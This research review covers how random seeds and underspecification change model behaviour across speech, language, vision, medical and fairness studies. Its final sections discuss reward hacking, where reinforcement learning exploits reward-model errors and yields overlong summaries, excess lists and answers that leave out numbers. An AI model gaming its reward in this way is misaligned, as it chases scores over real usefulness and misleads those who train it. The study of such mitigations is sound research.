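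On held-out clean LibriSpeech recordings, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The model with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. A larger version with 8 billion weights, trained with three seeds, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

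Error rates tend to vary more when they are higher, so Ginjala and colleagues also divided each standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, but most of it seems to come from the shift. Test set size doesn't explain the increase. When they enlarged a test of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, sampling uncertainty shrank by a factor of nine, but the variation between seeds barely changed.

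The seed also affected how much the models' error rates differed between groups of speakers. The researchers measured this gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. They compared three seeds at three levels of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8%. For the gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%.

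Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings weakened the effect. The seed now mattered more than compression in only six of 30 combinations of speaker attribute and fairness measure, down from 23. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain this, because increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours had made the seeds differ more. Six seeds and one family of models are too few for precise figures, but the difference between 0.04 and 8.57 points is too large for the small sample to matter much.

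### Retraining language models

Researchers rarely pretrain a language model more than once because pretraining is expensive. An early exception was Google's MultiBERTs (2022), a set of 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds, five times as many as in the stress tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that generate text. It added 45 newly trained models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

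Pretraining was mostly stable. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose training loss had suddenly jumped. A developer would notice such jumps without a stress test. Despite their similar average accuracy, the models often gave different answers to individual questions. On two sets of science questions, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. If four answers were equally common, two models would choose the same one about 63% of the time.

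*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models from this collection, using five seeds per size. Early in training, the models learn how common each token is, and their predictions become alike. The predictions then diverge as the models start to use context, even though every model keeps improving. Later, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do. At the end of training, agreement was high for common words and function words such as "the", but for rare tokens it was lower than before training. Ordinary text consists mostly of common words, so an average over it can hide these differences.

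Other skills can be all or nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models fell into two separate groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that largely failed. Larger models succeeded more often.

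They also found two groups in a pretrained language model. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values and retrained it on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the 80 copies scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large consistently reached at least 25% with the same mix. The two groups also appeared in the loss, so they don't just result from counting answers as right or wrong.

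Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, saw similar variety in 270 transformers trained on data that fit two rules. Some learned to count and others learned a hierarchical rule, depending on the seed and training settings.

These results are compatible with the stability of the PolyPythias models. Van der Wal and colleagues mostly measured broad averages, while Zhao and colleagues looked at single skills in models that were barely large enough to learn them. Ten seeds per size are also few for finding a rare failure. If 10% of training runs fail, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all succeed, and their small standard deviation won't reveal the problem.

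### From one shifted test to another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that does well on one shifted test also does well on others. They used natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from the stress tests. They fine-tuned three families of language models on one dataset and, during training, repeatedly tested them on seven others. Better models tend to do better on all the tests, so the researchers first subtracted the score that a model's in-domain accuracy would predict, which left the model's distance from the accuracy line.

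These distances showed no general pattern. For example, the correlation between two of the tests, RTE and PAWS, was 0.63 for OPT 2.7B and −0.99 for OLMo2 7B. One version of OPT 30B was right on 86.0% of examples in one shifted dataset but only 49.7% in another, where guessing would give 50%.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Boglioni and colleagues used at most 128 training examples and three runs per model, and successive measurements from one run are not independent. Some models scored close to chance on several tests, so part of what remained after the subtraction was probably noise. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, found that the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models on several similar collections of photographs was linearly related to their accuracy on the original test. Accuracy on one shifted test may therefore predict accuracy under closely related shifts fairly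 well, but it is a poor substitute for testing on different ones.

### Comparing two methods

The medical-imaging simulation in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* puts numbers on what seeds do to claims that one method beats another. It asks how likely it is that the method with the better measured score is actually the worse one, and treats a probability above 5% as too high. The usual calculation considers only the limited number of test cases, which gives a standard error $SE$ for the difference between the two scores. The simulation adds the variance between seeds for each method:

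$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

Here $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds, which the simulation sets to one percentage point. For networks that outline organs or tumours, its typical values imply the following minimum differences between two methods, in percentage points:

| Test cases | Without seed variation | With seed variation |
|---|---|---|
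| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

More test cases can't remove the uncertainty from random seeds. Even with unlimited cases, a method that leads by one point would have a 24% chance of being worse. In the simulation for classification, differences of 6 points can be unreliable with fewer than 300 cases.

These thresholds are probably too high for large test sets. The estimate of one point comes from studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, and Jordan's results imply that much of the variation between seeds in such small test sets is sampling noise. The formula already includes that noise in $SE$, so using the one-point estimate as well counts part of it twice. On shifted data, however, the real variation between seeds can be far larger than one point, as it was for the speech models on Common Voice.

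The extra terms matter for claims about methods, because another run of the same method would give a different network. The remedy is to train several networks with each method and compare the averages. With five networks per method and 1,000 test cases, the minimum difference in the table would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.3. Someone comparing only two finished networks on a given kind of data needs enough test cases of that kind, but no further training runs.

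## Choosing among equally accurate models

A deep ensemble averages several near-optimal models, and in the 2019 benchmark this usually gave the most reliable confidence estimates under shift. D'Amour and colleagues draw a different lesson from the variety among such models. If some equally accurate networks rely on surgical ink and others on the shape of the lesion, an average still includes the ones that rely on ink. A developer may do better to pick a network that relies on shape, or to constrain the pipeline so that it returns only such networks.

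### Averaging and selecting compared

An ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by the variance $V$ of their predictions, according to the identity in the Columbia study. If the best member's score is lower than that average by $L$, the ensemble scores better than the best member when $V > L$.

Suppose five of ten networks rely on shape and five on ink, and a malignant lesion has no ink on it. The shape networks give "malignant" a probability of 0.9, and the ink networks give it 0.1. The ensemble's Brier score is the members' average score, 0.82, minus the variance of their predictions, 0.32, which is 0.50. A shape network scores 0.02, so selecting one is far better than using the ensemble.

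Now suppose that each network is right on 80% of lesions, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but that their errors are unrelated. No network is better than the others, so selecting one doesn't help, but averaging the predictions of all ten lowers the Brier score from 0.34 to about 0.16.

Averaging helps somewhat even in the first case, because the ensemble's confidence falls to 50% and a clinic would refer the patient to a doctor. But this depends on how many of the networks rely on ink. If eight of the ten did, the ensemble would be 74% confident that the malignant lesion is harmless. The mix of networks depends on how easily training finds each solution, which has little to do with whether that solution is right.

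D'Amour and colleagues compared averaging models with selecting the best one, using their 50 copies of ResNet-50. On pixelated images, the average of all 50 did not beat the best single copy. This is plausible because accuracy on those images had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across copies, which typically puts the best of 50 about 5.4 points above the mean. On ordinary ImageNet images, selecting would gain only about 0.2 points, while averaging five networks in the original DeepMind experiments lowered the error by about three points. Averaging should therefore work better when the copies are about equally good, and selecting when they differ widely.

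The researchers apparently identified the best copy using the same images they used for the comparison, but the test set is so large that this hardly affects the result. To choose a copy this way in practice, a developer would need labelled pixelated images and would have to know in advance that pixelation matters.

### Selecting by stress test

How much a developer gains by selecting depends on how well the selection score predicts the performance that users need. If the two have a correlation of $\rho$ and performance has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across $n$ models, the expected gain is roughly

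$$\rho\,\sigma\,z_n$$

where $z_n$ is the typical lead of the best of $n$ random draws, in standard deviations. For 50 models it is about 2.25. Among models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, $\rho$ is close to zero for that test, so developers need another one. D'Amour and Heller recommend that anyone who builds a model for real use first specify a protocol of stress tests. They note that guidelines for reporting medical studies have long included a similar step, external validation.

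A developer who uses a small stress test to choose a model can overestimate how much better that model is. Suppose the test has only 200 labelled pixelated images. At 20% accuracy, sampling error in the scores can have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for the real differences between copies. The copy with the highest score would appear to be about 8.3 points better than the average copy but would really be about 3.5 points better. Selecting it still helps, but the developer needs new images to measure the improvement.

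A developer can also end up selecting a model that does well on only one test. D'Amour and colleagues found that the copies' results were only weakly correlated across stress tests. If the correlation between accuracy on pixelated images and accuracy on low-contrast images were 0.1, choosing the best of the 50 copies on pixelated images would raise accuracy on low-contrast images by only about 0.2 points. Developers therefore need a test for each important requirement. D'Amour and Heller expect developers to keep revising their tests because requirements and conditions of use change.

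### Removing information

A developer can prevent some bad models by constraining training, instead of choosing among finished models. In the kidney-injury experiment, some networks depended heavily on the time of day at which doctors ordered tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained a network without the timestamps, and it scored 0.368 on the ordinary test, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the networks that had them. Removing the timestamps did not lower the score, so they were not necessary for a good one.

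It did not remove all the information about timing, however. The time of day could still be predicted from the remaining data with 85% accuracy, probably because doctors order different tests at different hours. A network could still learn the hospital's schedule indirectly. The unchanged score also doesn't show that the new network would work better at another hospital, which would need a separate test.

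### Counterfactual invariance

Often there is no column to delete, because the unwanted information is mixed into the input. The sentiment of a product review, for example, affects words throughout the text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it would mean for a model to ignore such a factor. Let $Z$ be the factor and $X(z)$ the text that the same author would have written if $Z$ had been $z$. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

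$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Nobody can observe both versions of a real review, so the researchers derived statistical conditions that every invariant model meets and that ordinary data can test. The right condition depends on how the data arose:

| | Text influences the label | Label influences the text |
|---|---|---|
| Example label $Y$ | how many readers find a product review helpful | a film's star rating |
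| Factor to ignore, $Z$ | sentiment | genre |
| Condition | predictions are independent of $Z$ | predictions are independent of $Z$ among cases with the same $Y$ |

The condition on the left applies when a common cause links the label and the factor. For example, book buyers may write more positive reviews and also mark reviews as helpful more often.

A model can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose 80% of the horror films in a collection have good ratings, but only 40% of the romantic comedies do. A model that predicts every rating correctly will predict good ratings more often for horror films, so it violates the condition on the left. Forcing it to meet that condition would make it less accurate. It meets the condition on the right, because among films with the same rating its predictions don't depend on genre.

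To enforce a condition, the training program adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of $Z$, either over all the data or separately for each true label. Veitch and colleagues tested both versions with BERT. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that their form indicated a random binary factor correlated with the review's score. They then switched the form in the test reviews. With the matching penalty, the switch changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty.

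They also replaced positive adjectives with negative ones in real reviews, and vice versa. The matching penalty again made the predictions more stable. On a task where the label influences the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to these changes than it was with no penalty.

The matching penalty also helped on shifted data. In the helpfulness task, the label matched sentiment in 30% of the training reviews, so an ordinary network learned to use the negative association between them. When the two matched in 80% of the test reviews, that network did worse than chance. Networks trained with the penalty did better on those reviews but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

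This loss of accuracy distinguishes the method from removing timestamps. Sentiment helped predict the label in training, so the failure was partly structural, and choosing among the most accurate models could not have avoided it. In natural language inference, where negation words often accompany contradictions, the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of sentence pairs where the model did worst and slightly reduced overall accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair.

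The method also requires a record of the unwanted factor and a correct understanding of what causes what. Meeting the statistical condition doesn't guarantee that each prediction is invariant. If the relevant part of the text is naturally correlated with the factor, the penalty also removes useful information.

### Training models to differ

A developer who can't name the unwanted factor in advance may still recognise a bad model by its mistakes. Selecting then works only if training has produced a good model to select. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that networks trained separately tend to learn the same simple feature, and proposed a method that deliberately produces different ones:

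1. Give one network several final layers, called heads, and train each to classify the labelled training data.
2. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data from the place of use.
3. Label a few of the new examples on which the heads disagree most.
4. Keep the head that is most accurate on these examples.

If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, one head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both will fit the training data perfectly. A single labelled photograph of a cow on sand then shows which head to keep. The heads' predictions on the new photographs need to be independent rather than just different, because two heads that always gave opposite answers would be using the same feature.

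The clearest test used photographs of water birds and land birds. Lee and colleagues removed all training images in which the background didn't match the bird, but kept such images in the unlabelled data. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose between the two networks gave 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. The new method reached 82.4%. With four new labels, it also outperformed two other adaptation methods that used 128 labels.

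The method also worked on a more realistic problem, the Camelyon17 tumour dataset, where models with equal test accuracy had differed widely. It reached 90.4% accuracy at the unseen hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data.

Results on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, were less convincing. When the researchers tuned every method for accuracy on the worst-served group, the new method reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competitor. When they tuned for average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, the new method stayed at 55.0% on that group and the competitor fell to 40.6%.

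The method depends on unlabelled data in which the features don't always appear together. If all the new photographs also showed cows on grass and camels on sand, training would not lead one head to use the animal and the other to use the background. The method also can't repair a structural failure, in which the best training score requires using both features, because all the heads will then use both.

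### Fairness at a second site

A developer can also select or adjust a model to work equally well for different groups of patients. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found that a model which does this at one site may not do it at another.

Google researchers trained ten copies of a network to recognise skin conditions, using cases from 17 clinics in two US states. On held-out cases from the same clinics, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points, which a fairness check on only the US cases would not have revealed.

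Whether fairness carries over depends on which parts of the data change. Take a common criterion, equalized odds, which requires that among patients with the same true outcome, predictions don't depend on the group. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the outcome and $a$ the group, the gap on this measure stays the same provided that

$$P_{\text{new}}(x \mid y, a) = P_{\text{old}}(x \mid y, a)$$

Patients in the same group with the same condition must look alike to the model at both sites. It doesn't matter if one site has more elderly patients or more cases of eczema.

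Schrouff and colleagues tested this by comparing one part of the data at a time. For example, to see whether skin conditions differed in frequency for reasons other than age and sex, they first reweighted the patients so that the two sites matched on both. They found that the age distribution, the frequency of some conditions and the images all differed between the sites. They call this a compound shift, and it violates the condition stated above.

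In a second experiment, the researchers tested a common remedy. They trained a model on 80% of 17,641 patients from general intensive-care units to predict stays of more than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the groups with lower accuracy differed. For patients aged 45 to 64, the model was relatively inaccurate in the general units but relatively accurate in the cardiac ones.

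They then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4, probably because the adjustment compensated for errors in the general units that did not occur in the cardiac ones. A more precise adjustment in the general units would not have helped, since the gap there was already almost gone.

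According to the theory, removing the features that change between sites would have left the intensive-care model with no usable features. The researchers recommend collecting some data early from the places where people will use a model, and continuing to monitor fairness after deployment. Their tests for shift find differences more reliably than they rule them out, because a small sample can hide a real change.

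### Reward models

Training can also create a shift by itself. Developers often improve a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a probability, the model's probability that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

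$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\bigr)$$

Developers then generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods move the outputs away from the answers that people rated and favour answers whose scores are too high. Researchers call exploiting these errors reward hacking.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether underspecification contributes to this problem. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, included D'Amour and Heller. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, using different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out pairs of summaries, the largest reward models were right 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

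The reward models differed much more on the answers they selected. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually chose different answers from the same set of 16. This alone is weak evidence, because several of the 16 may be about equally good. The scores they gave each other's top choices are more informative. The answers one reward model scored highest also received fairly high scores from others fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but significantly lower scores from those with different pretraining seeds. Using larger reward models did not eliminate this difference. Agreement between reward models also fell as reinforcement learning continued.

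This suggests averaging several reward models, but their scores are not directly comparable. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt leaves the probability above unchanged. One model may therefore score two answers 2 and 1 while an equivalent model scores them −5 and −6. If a developer took the lowest score across these models, it would always come from the second. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

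One study compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Each ensemble was used to choose the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether that summary was better than one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

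The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the other models' errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, also favoured the ensembles with different pretraining seeds on summaries. On a chatbot task, its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat single reward models.

Correlated errors explain why the pretraining seed matters. If each reward model's error has a variance of $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $c$, the average of $M$ models has an error variance of

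$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right)$$

With five models, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.4 leaves 52%. Reward models fine-tuned from the same weights start with the same features, so they tend to misjudge the same answers. Models pretrained with different seeds start with different features. In this experiment, the seed also determined which part of the pretraining text each copy read, so the greater variety doesn't come only from random starting weights.

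### Errors that survive averaging

The formula covers only random errors. If all five reward models overrate long summaries by one point, so does their average. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, which Eisenstein and colleagues also tried, doesn't help where the models agree. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, so it can turn a small shared bias into a large change in the outputs.

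Several problems remained even when the models in the ensemble had different pretraining seeds. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, summaries were twice as long, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. About half of the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the chance of errors but makes the summaries less useful.

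Ensembles still reduced reward hacking. With a single reward model, the judge's score often fell while the training reward kept rising. When the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, this happened only for the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures occur far from the rated answers, where all the models make the same errors when they extrapolate. They recommend research on methods that account for distance from the training data, as SNGP does for classifiers, but did not test any.

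Later research has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that share one network between several final layers, fine-tune a small set of additional weights for each member, or average the weights of several reward models into one. In one comparison it cites, separate sets of additional weights prevented reward hacking better than separate final layers did, which fits the idea that members need different features. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on additional weights and weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning, so it reduces computation but loses the variety that helped most in their experiments.

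New human ratings could correct errors that the reward models share, depending on which answers people rate. Rating the answers on which the models disagree most, as Lee and colleagues do with images, would help a developer choose between the models. It would probably miss the overlong summaries, because every reward model in the ensemble gave them high scores. To find such errors, people also need to rate answers on which the models agree.
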